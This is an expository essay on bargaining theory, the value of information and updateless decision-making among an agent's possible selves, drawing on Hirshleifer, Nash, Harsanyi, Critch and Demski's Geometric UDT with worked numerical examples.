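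In a footnote to *Geometric UDT*, Demski notes that the two sources of gains are similar. Suppose that in the puppy world Omega simulates the rainbow world, and creates or destroys puppies depending on what happens there. Someone who cares only about real puppies then has a reason to care about the rainbow world too. An observer who saw this person make sacrifices for another branch could not tell from the behaviour alone whether they had nosy values or believed in Omega.

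### News that arrives before the deal

Insurance works only if people don't know who will need it. Hirshleifer concluded that releasing accurate information to everyone for free can make everyone worse off.

Imagine two farmers, one on a hill and the other in a valley. In a wet year the hill farm yields 49 sacks of grain and the valley farm yields 1. In a dry year the yields are reversed. The two kinds of year are equally likely. For each farmer the value of a harvest is the square root of the number of sacks, so an extra sack matters more when she has few. If they agree beforehand to split the total, each has 25 sacks in any year, with a value of 5. If they do not, each has an even chance of 49 sacks or 1, and the expected value is

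½ × √49 + ½ × √1 = ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4.

If a forecaster announces the weather before the farmers agree to share, the farmer who is going to have 49 sacks will refuse. Beforehand, each farmer therefore expects a value of 4 instead of the 5 she would get from sharing. Each would give up as many as 9 of her 25 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet, since the remaining 16 would still be worth 4 to her. Hirshleifer similarly argues that in an economy where people only exchange what they already have, those who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they trade.

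The two farms together produce 50 sacks every year, with or without the forecaster's announcement, so someone who looked only at the total would see no harm. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, proves something similar for competitive markets. In economies where demand is the same as it would be if one hypothetical person owned all the wealth, better information makes every actual person worse off, while the hypothetical person is indifferent. An agent that thinks of itself as a single investor, and not as several possible selves with separate stakes, could overlook a loss in the same way.

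The harm depends on the farmers hearing the forecast before they sign, and on the forecast having no other use. If they sign first, they have 25 sacks each whatever the forecast. Now suppose the forecast comes before planting and lets each farmer choose seed that adds 15 sacks to her harvest. Without an agreement, the farmers get 64 and 16 sacks, for an expected value of ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6, compared with 5 from sharing without a forecast. If they sign the agreement before hearing the forecast, they share 80 sacks equally, for a value of about 6.3. Hirshleifer makes the same allowance for production, where the benefit of redirecting investment has to be weighed against the risk that the news creates.

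Genetic testing may provide a real example. *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) cites a survey of relatives of people with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57 per cent of those interviewed declined a free test for the mutation. The possibility of losing health insurance was only one of several reasons against testing, so the percentage doesn't measure the size of the effect. But the logic is the same as for the farmers: an insurer will not cover a risk on the old terms once the result is known.

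Later economists have found cases in which information helps. In Hatchondo's model, people trade partly because they face different risks and partly because they hold different beliefs, which can discourage them from sharing risk. More precise information brings their beliefs closer together, and this can outweigh the harm that Hirshleifer described. *The Two Faces of Information* describes people who have no insurance contracts. Public news helps them protect themselves by responding to shocks, but it also limits how much risk they can trade with one another. Whether the news makes society better off depends on which effect is larger, even when the news is free and precise.

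### What an agent loses by choosing late

Whether an agent loses anything by waiting to learn its values before fixing its policy depends on the stage at which one judges the policy. Holmstrom and Myerson compare six concepts of efficiency, three of which ignore the possibility that people misreport what they know. Those three differ only in the stage at which the policy is judged.

- A policy is *ex ante efficient* if no feasible alternative gives everyone at least as much expected utility, and someone more, calculated before anyone has learned anything private.
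- It is *interim efficient* if no feasible alternative is at least as good for everyone, and better for someone, whatever each person may have privately learned.
- It is *ex post efficient* if no feasible alternative is at least as good for everyone in every state of the world, and better for someone in some state.

An improvement in every state is also an improvement on average, so every ex ante efficient policy is interim efficient, and every interim efficient policy is ex post efficient. The reverse does not hold. Without an agreement, for example, one farmer has 49 sacks in a wet year and the other has 1. This outcome is ex post efficient because any transfer would hurt one of them. It is not ex ante efficient, because both would have expected to be better off sharing before they knew the weather.

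The definitions apply to tastes as well as harvests. Hahn and Yannelis, for instance, let each person's utility function vary with the state of the world. We can apply the definitions to the coin by treating the paperclip standard and the lollipop standard as two parties.

If values are branch-bound, self-service is efficient at all three stages, and an agent that waits until it knows what it wants loses nothing.

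If the values are actual-world values, self-service is ex ante inefficient, since both parties expect more from "trade". But in L, the choice is between 1 paperclip and 10 lollipops, and the parties prefer different options. Neither result is better for both, so self-service is ex post efficient. The same is true in P. So an agent's choice in each world can be impossible to improve without harming one party, even though both parties would have rejected its policy beforehand. The agent has lost the chance to give up 1 paperclip in L in return for 10 in P. No choice in L can secure that exchange, because by then the agent can no longer affect the chances of anything in P.

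With cross-branch values, self-service is inefficient at the interim stage too. The paperclip and lollipop selves each know what they value and still rank 10 above 1. The loss here comes from the two selves choosing separately, not from learning their values. If they could settle both acts together, they would still prefer "trade" to self-service.

The other three concepts add incentive constraints, which matter when a policy relies on what people report. If the farmers could hide their harvests, the one with 49 sacks might claim to have only 1. Insuring against a change of taste would be harder still, because an insurer can inspect a burnt house but cannot easily check whether a client has really come to need expensive things. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule *durable* if it can withstand unanimous rejection, and they prove that some efficient rules are durable.

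The timing of the agreement also matters. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) examines arguments that people can reach an efficient result if they agree on a procedure before they observe their private information. If they agree afterwards, they may face further restrictions, partly because an offer can reveal what the person making it knows. For example, if the hill farmer has privately seen a drought forecast and suddenly proposes to share the harvest, her neighbour has good reason to refuse.

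## How the possible selves would divide the gains

With cross-branch values, the paperclip and lollipop selves both prefer "trade" and several other policies to self-service. The third claim is that they could agree on one of these policies. Each outcome can be written as (paperclips, lollipops), totaled over both worlds. Self-service gives (1, 1) and "trade" gives (10, 10). Making only paperclips gives (11, 0), and making only lollipops gives (0, 11). The variant of "trade" that puts a fifth of the effort in L into paperclips gives (10.2, 8). Before the toss, the expected figures are half of these under either cross-branch or actual-world values, so the comparisons are the same.

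A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy makes one self better off without making another worse off. Of the five policies, only self-service is not Pareto optimal.

### Weighted sums

One way to choose among the policies is to set an exchange rate between paperclips and lollipops. Paperclips get a weight *w* between 0 and 1, lollipops get 1 − *w*, and the agent picks the policy with the highest weighted total. "Trade" scores 10 whatever *w* is. Making only paperclips scores 11*w*, and making only lollipops scores 11(1 − *w*), so "Trade" scores highest when *w* is between 1/11 and 10/11. Self-service always scores 1, so no weight makes it best.

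*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves the general result for a machine that acts for two parties, such as two nations or a couple with a domestic robot. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The proof doesn't depend on the parties being separate people, so it also covers two possible selves who must share one policy.

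If a policy has the highest weighted sum and both weights are positive, no other policy can help one self without hurting the other, since that would raise the sum. The proof in the other direction uses geometry. Suppose the agent can pick between two policies at random and then stick to its pick. On a graph of outcomes, it can then reach every point on the straight line between any two reachable outcomes, so the set of reachable outcomes is *convex*, meaning that it has no dents. The agent cannot reach any point above and to the right of a Pareto-optimal point, because that would be better for both selves. Neither this better region nor the reachable set has dents, so a straight line through the Pareto-optimal point can separate them. The line cannot slope upwards, or it would run into the better region. Its slope is an exchange rate, and at that rate no reachable outcome beats the chosen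 one.

The example of the doctor with bad news shows why the proof needs randomisation. Her vague answer scored 4 for honesty and 4 for compassion, while the truth scored 10 and 2, and the lie scored 0 and 8. Neither alternative beats the vague answer on both values, but no weighting of the two values makes it the best option. If she can toss a coin between the truth and the lie, she can average 5 on each value, so the vague answer is no longer Pareto optimal.

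If lollipops have a weight of zero, a policy can have the highest score while wasting effort that could have made lollipops without reducing the number of paperclips. Critch still counts such a policy as Pareto optimal, because he requires only that no alternative be better for both parties. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restate the theorem with the stricter definition used here, under which a policy with a zero weight can fail to be Pareto optimal.

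The economist John Harsanyi had reached weighted sums by another route in 1955. His question was how to rank options on behalf of a group. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sets out a version of the answer. Suppose a compromise utility function ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every member of the group does. Then it must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. Harsanyi's theorem is about how to rank options and Critch's is about which policies are efficient, but neither settles the weights. (Harsanyi argued for equal weights separately, by imagining someone who doesn't know whose place in society they will have.)

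Treutlein writes about cooperation between agents so far apart in the universe that they can never communicate. Selves in different branches can't communicate either. He proves that if such agents maximise different weighted sums, and the limits on what each can achieve are smooth curves, the result is not Pareto optimal. This follows from the comparative advantage described earlier, since two agents who give up one good for another at different rates can both gain from a swap.

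In the coin example, the selves can be more partial and still choose "trade", because the frontier has a sharp corner at (10, 10). The paperclip self in L will make lollipops as long as its weight on paperclips is below 10/11, or about 0.91, and the same limit applies to the lollipop self in P. Each could therefore count its own good nine times as heavily as the other's, and they would still trade. They end up at self-service only if each self's weight on its own good is above that threshold. Using different weights in different branches is one reason to suspect that a self that reneges is incoherent.

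### The problem of units

With equal weights, "trade" scores 10 + 10 = 20 and making only paperclips scores 11. If the paperclip self's utility function is multiplied by 100, "trade" scores 1,010 and making only paperclips scores 1,100. The equal-weight rule then selects (11, 0), which leaves the lollipop self with nothing.

Scoring each paperclip at 100 instead of 1 changes neither self. A utility function represents what someone would choose, including between gambles, and multiplying it by a positive number leaves all those choices the same. But equal weights on the new scale amount to a weight of 100/101 on paperclips under the old one. A proposal for "equal weights" therefore doesn't specify any particular weights unless it also says how to fix the units.

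One remedy is to adjust the scales until every party's utilities have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread over the options. This works for the coin, where each self's totals under the four simple policies are 0, 1, 10 and 11. The adjustment puts the selves on the same scale, so "trade" wins whatever the original units were.

Equalising the spread of the parties' utilities puts them on a common scale, but Treutlein objects that maximising their sum can still leave someone worse off than with no agreement. In his example, two parties who act independently get (0, 0). The other possible outcomes are (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Both parties' utilities already have the same spread, so the adjustment doesn't change which outcome has the highest sum, which is (−1, 3). The first party would refuse to join because it would lose 1, and no outcome gives it more than 0.

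Pareto optimality doesn't ensure that every party would accept a bargain. Critch points out that serving one player with no regard for the other is Pareto optimal, though nobody would expect two nations to agree to it. An acceptable bargain has to account for what each party could get by walking away.

### The Nash bargain

What each party gets if there is no deal is the *disagreement point*. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that point, considering only outcomes in which neither ends up below it. If the disagreement point is (*d*₁, *d*₂), they maximise

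(*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂).

If the selves in the coin example fail to agree, each will serve itself, so the disagreement point is (1, 1). "Trade" gives each a gain of 9, and the product of the gains is 9 × 9 = 81.

| Outcome | Sum | Sum, paperclips × 100 | Product of gains | Product, paperclips × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 10) | 20 | 1,010 | 81 | 8,100 |
| (10.2, 8) | 18.2 | 1,028 | 64.4 | 6,440 |
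| (11, 0) | 11 | 1,100 | below disagreement point | below disagreement point |

Changing the unit multiplies every product by 100, so their order stays the same. Adding a constant to a utility function makes no difference either, because it raises the outcome and the disagreement point equally and leaves the gain unchanged.

Nash derived the product from conditions that a fair rule might satisfy. In Treutlein's presentation, the rule should be Pareto optimal, be unaffected by rescaling and treat the parties alike if their names are swapped. It should also satisfy *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that removing options nobody chose doesn't change the choice. Two of these conditions are enough for the coin example. The possible outcomes and the disagreement point look the same when the selves swap places, so both selves must get the same amount, and (10, 10) is the only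 Pareto-optimal outcome where they do.

The disagreement point can change the terms. Suppose the paperclip self could count on 9.5 paperclips without a deal, while the lollipop self could count on only 1 lollipop. The product for "trade" would be 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. For (10.2, 8) it would be 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, the highest available. The paperclip self would get the better terms it wanted because it would have less to lose if there were no deal.

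Other rules use the same information but divide the gains differently. Treutlein describes two parties who each spend resources on both parties' goals. The richer party has 10 units and gets a value of 1 from each unit that either party spends on its goal. The poorer party has 5 units and gets √(2*x*) from *x* units spent on its goal, calculated separately for each spender. If each party spends only on its own goal, the richer gets 10 and the poorer gets √10, or about 3.16. Both can do better, because the first units the richer party spends on the poorer party's goal achieve much more than the last units the poorer party spends on it.

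Under the Nash bargain, each party spends about 1.85 units on the poorer party's goal. The richer party gets 11.31 and the poorer one 3.84. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, proposed in 1975, gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Each then spends about 2.02 units on the poorer party's goal, and the richer party gets 10.96 and the poorer one 4.02. Both parties gain under either rule, but the richer one would prefer the Nash bargain and the poorer one the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

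Treutlein favours the Nash bargain, partly because models in which people take turns making offers also lead to it. His searches found more than ten times as many papers on it, though he says this may be because Nash is famous and his rule came first. Popularity matters in his setting because agents who cannot communicate have to choose the same rule independently.

An agent that chooses its policy before the coin toss doesn't have this problem, because it can do the whole calculation itself without a message from either self. But it still has to pick a rule for dividing the gains. In the coin example the symmetry makes that choice easy, and the third claim looks secure there. In an asymmetric case, the selves could agree on a policy only if they already accepted such a rule, and each would have reason to favour a rule that benefited it.

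### Puppies and rainbows

*Geometric UDT* applies the Nash bargain to an agent that is unsure of its own values. Demski treats each hypothesis about the true values as a bargainer. Write Hᵢ for a hypothesis, π for a policy and π_b for what happens without a bargain. The agent picks the policy that maximises the product, over all the hypotheses, of

E[*u* | Hᵢ, π] − E[*u* | Hᵢ, π_b].

Each factor in the Nash product is how much better one hypothesis does, by its own standard, than it would have without a deal. Demski says the choice of Nash's rule is mostly habit and that other rules deserve consideration.

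The machine that makes puppies or rainbows has four simple policies. The table gives the value of each policy under each hypothesis about what people want, and its average value if the hypotheses are equally likely.

| Policy | Branch-bound: puppies true | Branch-bound: rainbows true | Average | Cross-branch: puppies true | Cross-branch: rainbows true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 90 | 0 | 45 | 180 | 0 | 90 |
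| Always rainbows | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless machine that maximises the average therefore makes what people value if the values are branch-bound, and rainbows everywhere if they are cross-branch. The choice of rainbows depends on the units. If the puppy hypothesis's scale were 20 per cent larger, "always puppies" would average 108 and the machine would make puppies everywhere.

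Demski's disagreement point is the policy of an agent that updates on what it observes and acts on its new beliefs, which the table lists as "make what people value". An updating agent gives a hypothesis more control as the evidence for it grows. Using its policy as the fallback therefore guarantees that the result is at least as good under each hypothesis as it would have been if people had built an ordinary updating machine. The possible selves in the coin example have a similar reason to start from self-service, since that is what will happen if nobody arranges anything else.

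Bargainers can also create a harsher fallback by threatening to hurt the other side unless they get better terms. Treutlein shows that if the disagreement point consists of such threats, the resulting bargain can leave someone worse off than if everyone had acted independently. Threats wouldn't change anything in the coin example, because the paperclip self already gives the lollipop self nothing from world L by making a paperclip there, and it can't do worse.

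Neither version of the example offers both hypotheses a gain from the trade Demski suggests imagining, in which the puppy hypothesis gives up some puppies in return for concessions from the rainbow hypothesis. With branch-bound values, making what people value already gives each hypothesis the most it could get. With cross-branch values, suppose the machine devotes a fraction *f* of its total effort in the two worlds to puppies. The puppy hypothesis then gets 180*f* and the rainbow hypothesis gets 200(1 − *f*). All possible outcomes lie on a straight line from (180, 0) to (0, 200), and the disagreement point (90, 100) is its midpoint. Any move along the line helps one hypothesis and hurts the other, so the bargain can only keep each at the level it started from.

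This protection rules out "always rainbows", but it doesn't ensure that the machine will act on what it learns. "Make the opposite" also gives (90, 100), as does splitting the effort evenly in both worlds. The policy of making what people value does better than these only if the hypotheses give somewhat more weight to the real world than to the unreal one.

The weighted-sum theorem applies here too, with probabilities as the weights. Because the bargain is Pareto optimal, it also maximises expected utility under some set of odds. Demski calls these odds a "fair prior" and the even odds the "honest prior". In the cross-branch example, the fair prior gives puppies a probability of about 52.6 per cent, because 180 × 0.526 is about the same as 200 × 0.474. But at those odds every policy in the table scores about 94.7, so a machine that had only the fair prior could still make nothing but rainbows.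 Critch notes that straight stretches of frontier cause this difficulty in general, and suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves.

### Counting the hypotheses

The Nash product also depends on the number of bargainers. Treutlein considers three parties, two of whom have the same goal, dividing one unit of gain. If the shared goal gets *g*, the Nash product is *g* × *g* × (1 − *g*), which is largest when *g* is two-thirds. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the shared goal half. Treutlein counts the larger share in Nash's favour, because a goal held by two parties ought to get more than a goal held by one.

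The same feature looks like a defect for hypotheses inside a single agent. Someone could raise the paperclips' share by splitting "the agent wants paperclips" into one hypothesis for agents with long names and another for agents with short names, without changing what the agent might want.

Demski's second formula raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. If the paperclip hypothesis has a probability of one-half, its factor is *g*^½. Splitting it into two hypotheses with a probability of one-quarter each gives *g*^¼ × *g*^¼, which is again *g*^½, so the split no longer has any effect.

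Doubling a hypothesis's gain multiplies the product by 2^*p*, where *p* is the hypothesis's probability, whether the gain was large or small. More probable hypotheses therefore always have more influence on which policy is chosen. A commenter mistakenly worried that this would favour improbable hypotheses when the gains are below 1, because a small power of a small number is relatively large.

The same commenter's other worry was better founded. If a policy leaves two hypotheses worse off than the disagreement point, both factors are negative, so their product is positive. In the branch-bound version of the puppy example, "make the opposite" gives losses of 90 and 100, so its product is 9,000, while "make what people value" has a product of 0. The formula as written in the post would therefore select the worst policy in the table. Nash avoids this problem by allowing only outcomes that leave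 nobody below the disagreement point, and the commenter expected that an assumption like this would fix it.

### Opposed hypotheses

Demski raises a more serious problem. Suppose the agent might also turn out to love staples or to hate them equally strongly. Whatever one of these hypotheses gains, the other loses, so if neither is to end up worse off, both must gain zero. The Nash product for "trade" then becomes 9 × 9 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for self-service. A rule that maximises the product now ranks the two policies equally, although "trade" would help two hypotheses and harm none. When a reader asked whether one conflicting pair really makes the whole rule fail, Demski agreed that it did.

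Treutlein follows a standard step in bargaining theory and restricts the bargain to parties who can gain without making anyone else worse off. This excludes the staple self. The paperclip and lollipop selves can both gain this way, so they bargain as before.

The repair has odd results when one of the opposed selves was a party to the trade. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent will hate paperclips as much as the paperclip self loves them, in every world. The hater would veto "Trade", which would raise the total from 1 paperclip to 10. But the agent could still make 10 lollipops in L and, in P, put a tenth of its effort into paperclips and the rest into lollipops, for an outcome of (1, 10.9). The lollipop self would then get nearly everything it could want, while the paperclip self would lose its whole share of the gains because of an opponent who will almost certainly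 never exist. Raising each self's gain to the power of its probability doesn't help, since even a very improbable self must be left no worse off.

If the list of hypotheses is so broad that each one has an exact opposite, no Pareto improvement exists. Demski expects this to happen often with machine learning methods. The post proposes requiring Pareto optimality only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. The agent would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out before it bargained, and the bargaining theory doesn't help with that decision.

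### Whether the protection is worth its price

Demski's partial concession to the reader who defended "always rainbows" comes from an earlier draft, which Demski left below the final reply. The bargain guarantees only that no hypothesis does worse than it would under an updating machine. In the final reply, Demski argues that people would know the bargain to be better by their true values, whatever those are. On the figures above, this is too strong, because if people value rainbows in both worlds, "always rainbows" gives them 200 and the bargain gives them 100.

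Demski compared the reasoning to that of a statistician who wants a method that works whatever the true frequency in a population is, even if another method does better on average under some assumption about that frequency. An agent that accepts the bargain in the puppy example gives up 5 units of expected utility to avoid a 50% chance of getting nothing. Someone who trusts both the odds and the utility scales has no obvious reason to accept that loss. The case for accepting it is stronger if the scales are arbitrary, because the 5 units are then arbitrary too.

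Another reader suggested a simpler solution: giving the machine different preferences from the start. It would want its output to match the values of the people it observes, and would not care about making the right thing in every possible world. This would make its values branch-bound, so it would learn what people want without any bargaining. But if people have cross-branch values, the machine's values would differ from theirs, and in a case like the coin example it would pass up the 9 extra units each side could have had.

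### Types of a single player

Economists faced a related problem when they extended Nash's theory to people who don't know each other's circumstances. They call a player with a particular piece of private information a *type*. For example, a firm negotiating with a union may be rich or nearly bankrupt, and the union cannot tell which. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, propose a solution that maximises a generalised Nash product. In its usual form, the product has a factor for each type a player might be, raised to the power of that type's probability, so the rich firm and the nearly bankrupt firm both affect the solution even though only one of them exists.

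This closely resembles Demski's second formula. But Harsanyi and Selten maximise the product only over results that could arise from a certain kind of stable play in a bargaining game, in which each type acts in its own interest. The agent can choose "trade" before the coin toss without needing the paperclip self to agree, whereas Harsanyi and Selten's firm is already rich or poor when the talks begin. Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984) generalises Nash's solution differently, from three axioms. One is a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and another covers cases where chance decides which player may dictate the terms.

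An actual player can also have a selfish reason to consider the types it might have been. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) studies someone who has private information and sets the rules for their subordinates. This person's information affects which rules they prefer, but to keep it secret they must choose rules that don't depend on it. Myerson develops a theory of how to choose "inscrutably", so that the choice reveals nothing about the information.

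Suppose the owner of a used car knows whether it is faulty. If it is, he would prefer to sell it without a warranty. But if all owners of sound cars offer warranties, buyers will infer that a car without one is faulty. He may therefore do better to offer the same terms as the owner of a sound car would. Buyers can't tell the two types of owner apart if both offer the same terms, but each type must then choose terms that the other would also accept.

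The seller already knows what kind of car he has when he makes this compromise, and he makes it because of how the buyer will react. He need not care about possibilities that didn't come about. A paperclip self that deals with nobody else has nothing to hide and no such reason to compromise. One that wanted other people to trust it, and feared they would distrust paperclip lovers, might have to behave as its possible selves would have agreed to behave.

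An agent doesn't always lose by learning its type early. Mylovanov and Tröger, in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, consider cases in which each person's information affects only their own valuation, that information is independent across people, and people can pay each other in a currency they all value alike. In these cases, someone who already knows her type can still get the contract that would have been best for her before she knew it. The coin example has no such currency, because the paperclip self in L wants only paperclips and nobody in P can send it any.

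### Selves with different beliefs

So far the possible selves have agreed about the odds, but Critch's main result concerns parties who disagree. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

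A robot that maximised a sum with fixed weights could not give both Alice and Bob 27. With equal weights, for instance, it would halve the cake whatever the colour. Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must change the weights as the robot makes observations, multiplying each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1.

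In this example, the robot gives someone the whole cake if that person has more than two-thirds of the total weight. If Alice and Bob had each been only 60 per cent sure, the weights would have moved to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would have halved the cake. They would have wanted this too, because the bet would have been worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them.

The proof treats the two owners, Alice and Bob, as a single agent who doesn't know how a hidden coin has landed. The coin's odds are the starting weights, and its result decides both whose picture of the world is correct and whose utility function counts. The Pareto optimal policies for Alice and Bob are the ones that would be best for this agent. As the agent gathers evidence, it shifts towards the picture that predicted the evidence better and gives more weight to the utility function attached to that picture. If Alice and Bob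 have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

The gain from the bet is less secure than the gain from trading lollipops for paperclips, because Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the colour. To an observer who thought red and green equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each of them, which is less than half a cake. Critch and Russell also note that such agreements help only if the parties are still willing to honour them after the implicit bets are settled, and whoever loses the cake may not be willing.

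If an agent has a single set of beliefs about the coin, its possible selves have no bets to settle with each other. But Critch's rule also explains why it matters so much how their values are read. A branch-bound paperclip self cares only about L, so it judges policies as though L were certain, and the lollipop self judges them as though P were certain. When the agent finds itself in L, all the weight moves to the paperclip self, and the rule recommends that the agent serve its own values. With actual-world or cross-branch values, both selves judge the policy at even odds. The weights then stay fixed when the coin lands, and the rule still recommends making lollipops in L for any weight on paperclips between 1/11 and 10/11.

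## When to decide

The fourth claim is that an agent's possible selves gain more from a joint policy than they lose by deciding before the agent learns its values. This conflicts with most advice about decisions, which is to get free information before choosing. A well-known theorem supports that advice, but one of its conditions fails when an agent's values are about to change.

### The case for learning first

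In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. One of her examples is a photographer who has to decide whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take pictures only if the weather is fine.

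Suppose fine weather and rain are equally likely. The trip is worth 10 to him in fine weather and −6 in rain, and staying at home is worth 0. If he has to decide on Saturday, he will go, since the trip has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2. If he can look at the sky first, he will go only when it is fine, which has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

For the general proof, number the acts *j* and the possible observations *k*. Let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the probability of observation *k* times the expected utility of act *j* given that observation. Someone who chooses without looking needs one act for all observations, and can expect at most

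maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*).

Someone who looks can pick a different act for each observation, and expects

Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*).

Looking before deciding can't be worse, because the best act for each observation does at least as well as the one act chosen without looking. Looking and not looking have equal expected value only if a single act is best whatever the agent observes. For the photographer, going contributes 5 to the expected value in fine weather and −3 in rain, while staying contributes 0 in both. Without looking, the photographer does best to go, which gives 5 − 3 = 2. After looking, the photographer can go in fine weather and stay in rain, which gives 5 + 0 = 5.

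In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. The information must be free, and getting it must not change what the agent is asking about. Costello breaks the second condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to check that it is dry. The agent must also expect to revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act, which rules out a compulsive loser who learns the truth and picks the worst act available.

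The theorem can also fail for an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Suppose a fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box and leave a transparent one containing $1,000. She offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box. The agent knows that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and that this would be evidence that the opaque box is empty, so it declines the offer.

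For possible selves, the condition that matters is the one about choosing the best act, because "best" means best by the agent's present utilities. Suppose an agent values paperclips and lollipops at one point each, and knows that the coin toss will remove one of these tastes. If it had to make the same item in both worlds, it would expect 5.5 points. If it could learn which world it was in and keep its present tastes, it would get 10 points by making 10 lollipops in L or 10 paperclips in P. But the self that arrives in L will want only paperclips and will make one, so by the earlier agent's standard it behaves much like the compulsive loser. The change of taste causes the entire nine-point loss, since learning about the world would have helped.

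### Keeping options open

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a set of options now and one option from it later. Economists call such a set a *menu*.

Suppose a woman is booking a restaurant for next week and thinks she is equally likely to want fish or steak. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other one 2. A fish restaurant is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, and so is a steakhouse. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10. If she already knew which dish she would want, the restaurant that serves both would be worth no more than the better of the other two. Kreps showed that someone can be described as "uncertain about future tastes" if they never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one containing it, but may strictly prefer two menus combined to either alone.

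In the form in which the economist Sadowski writes it, the value of a menu *A* is

V(*A*) = Σₛ μ(*s*) max *u*ₛ(*x*),

where the maximum is over the items *x* in the menu. Here *s* is a possible taste, μ(*s*) is the weight on that taste and *u*ₛ is the utility function that goes with it. An observer sees only the choices between menus and infers the tastes from them. As *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) explains, these inferred tastes can also serve as a model of unforeseen contingencies. The woman need not have a list of future tastes in mind, and her uncertainty may show only in her wish to keep her options open.

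The formula seems to favour waiting, but its assumptions rule out the bargain. The person uses each taste to judge only the item she picks when she has that taste, so her values are branch-bound, and an agent with branch-bound values gains nothing from trade. The assumption that a larger menu is never worse also fails for an agent that likes both paperclips and lollipops before the toss. That agent would remove the paperclip equipment from world L if it could, because its later self will make 1 paperclip if it has both options but 10 lollipops if it can make only lollipops. Flexibility is valuable to an agent that is content for its later self to have its way, but an agent with a stake in the bargain may prefer fewer options.

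### Thinking more about what one wants

London and Mohseni extend Good's result from learning facts to refining values. Suppose a student values a medical career at 5. She has not thought about what kind of medicine she prefers, but expects that on reflection she would value one kind at 8 and another at 2. She doesn't yet know which. She can expect 5 if she takes whichever training place comes first, but she can choose the kind worth 8 if she reflects before choosing.

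The proof resembles Good's. The larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them, and strictly larger unless they are equal. Under the reflection principle in London and Mohseni's framework, the student's present valuation equals the average valuation she expects to have later. They also assume that her uncertainty is spread continuously over possible valuations, so an exact tie has probability zero. Refining the option therefore has a strictly positive expected value.

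But thinking takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each round of reflection adds less value than the one before, the agent should continue until the next round would add less than the time it takes is worth. If successive rounds add 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the time for each is worth 0.8, the student should stop after three, with a net gain of 7 − 2.4 = 4.6.

They find similar gains in bargaining. Suppose an orange is worth 10 to both an arborist and a baker. The arborist values the seeds at 8 and the rind at 2, and the baker the reverse. If they treat the orange as one thing, an equal split gives each of them 5. Once they see that it has two parts, the arborist can take the seeds and the baker the rind, for 8 each. If both get nothing when talks fail, the Nash product rises from 25 to 64. The gain depends on how much their values differ. If both had valued the seeds at 8, dividing the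 parts separately would not have raised the total.

London and Mohseni's theorem is that both bargainers do better in expectation. They explain this partly by saying that both parties benefit when the set of possible agreements grows and the Nash product rises. This isn't true of Nash bargains in general, since a move from (5, 5) to (4, 9) raises the product from 25 to 36 but hurts one side. It is less of a problem for the orange, because a Nash bargain gives each person at least half of what the whole is worth to them when the values of the parts add up and the fallback is zero.

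### Better options and lost insurance

These results are compatible with Hirshleifer's finding that public news can leave everyone worse off, because the gains and losses have different causes. The arborist and the baker discover an agreement they hadn't considered, which raises the total value from 10 to 16. The weather forecast adds nothing to the two farmers' total harvest and ends their chance to insure each other. London and Mohseni make the same distinction, noting that the gains they describe come from recognising more dimensions to trade over and do not depend on one party knowing something the other doesn't.

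Reflecting on her values may show a student a kind of medicine she would love. The same reflection may also show that she never cared about music, which ends any reason she had to compromise with the musician she might have turned out to be. She can avoid that loss by committing to the compromise before she reflects.

An agent that decides early can still act on what it learns. Even under "trade", it acts differently in L and in P. It could also commit to spending a tenth of its resources on the goals of its other possible selves, and the rest on whatever it wants after reflecting for as long as it likes.

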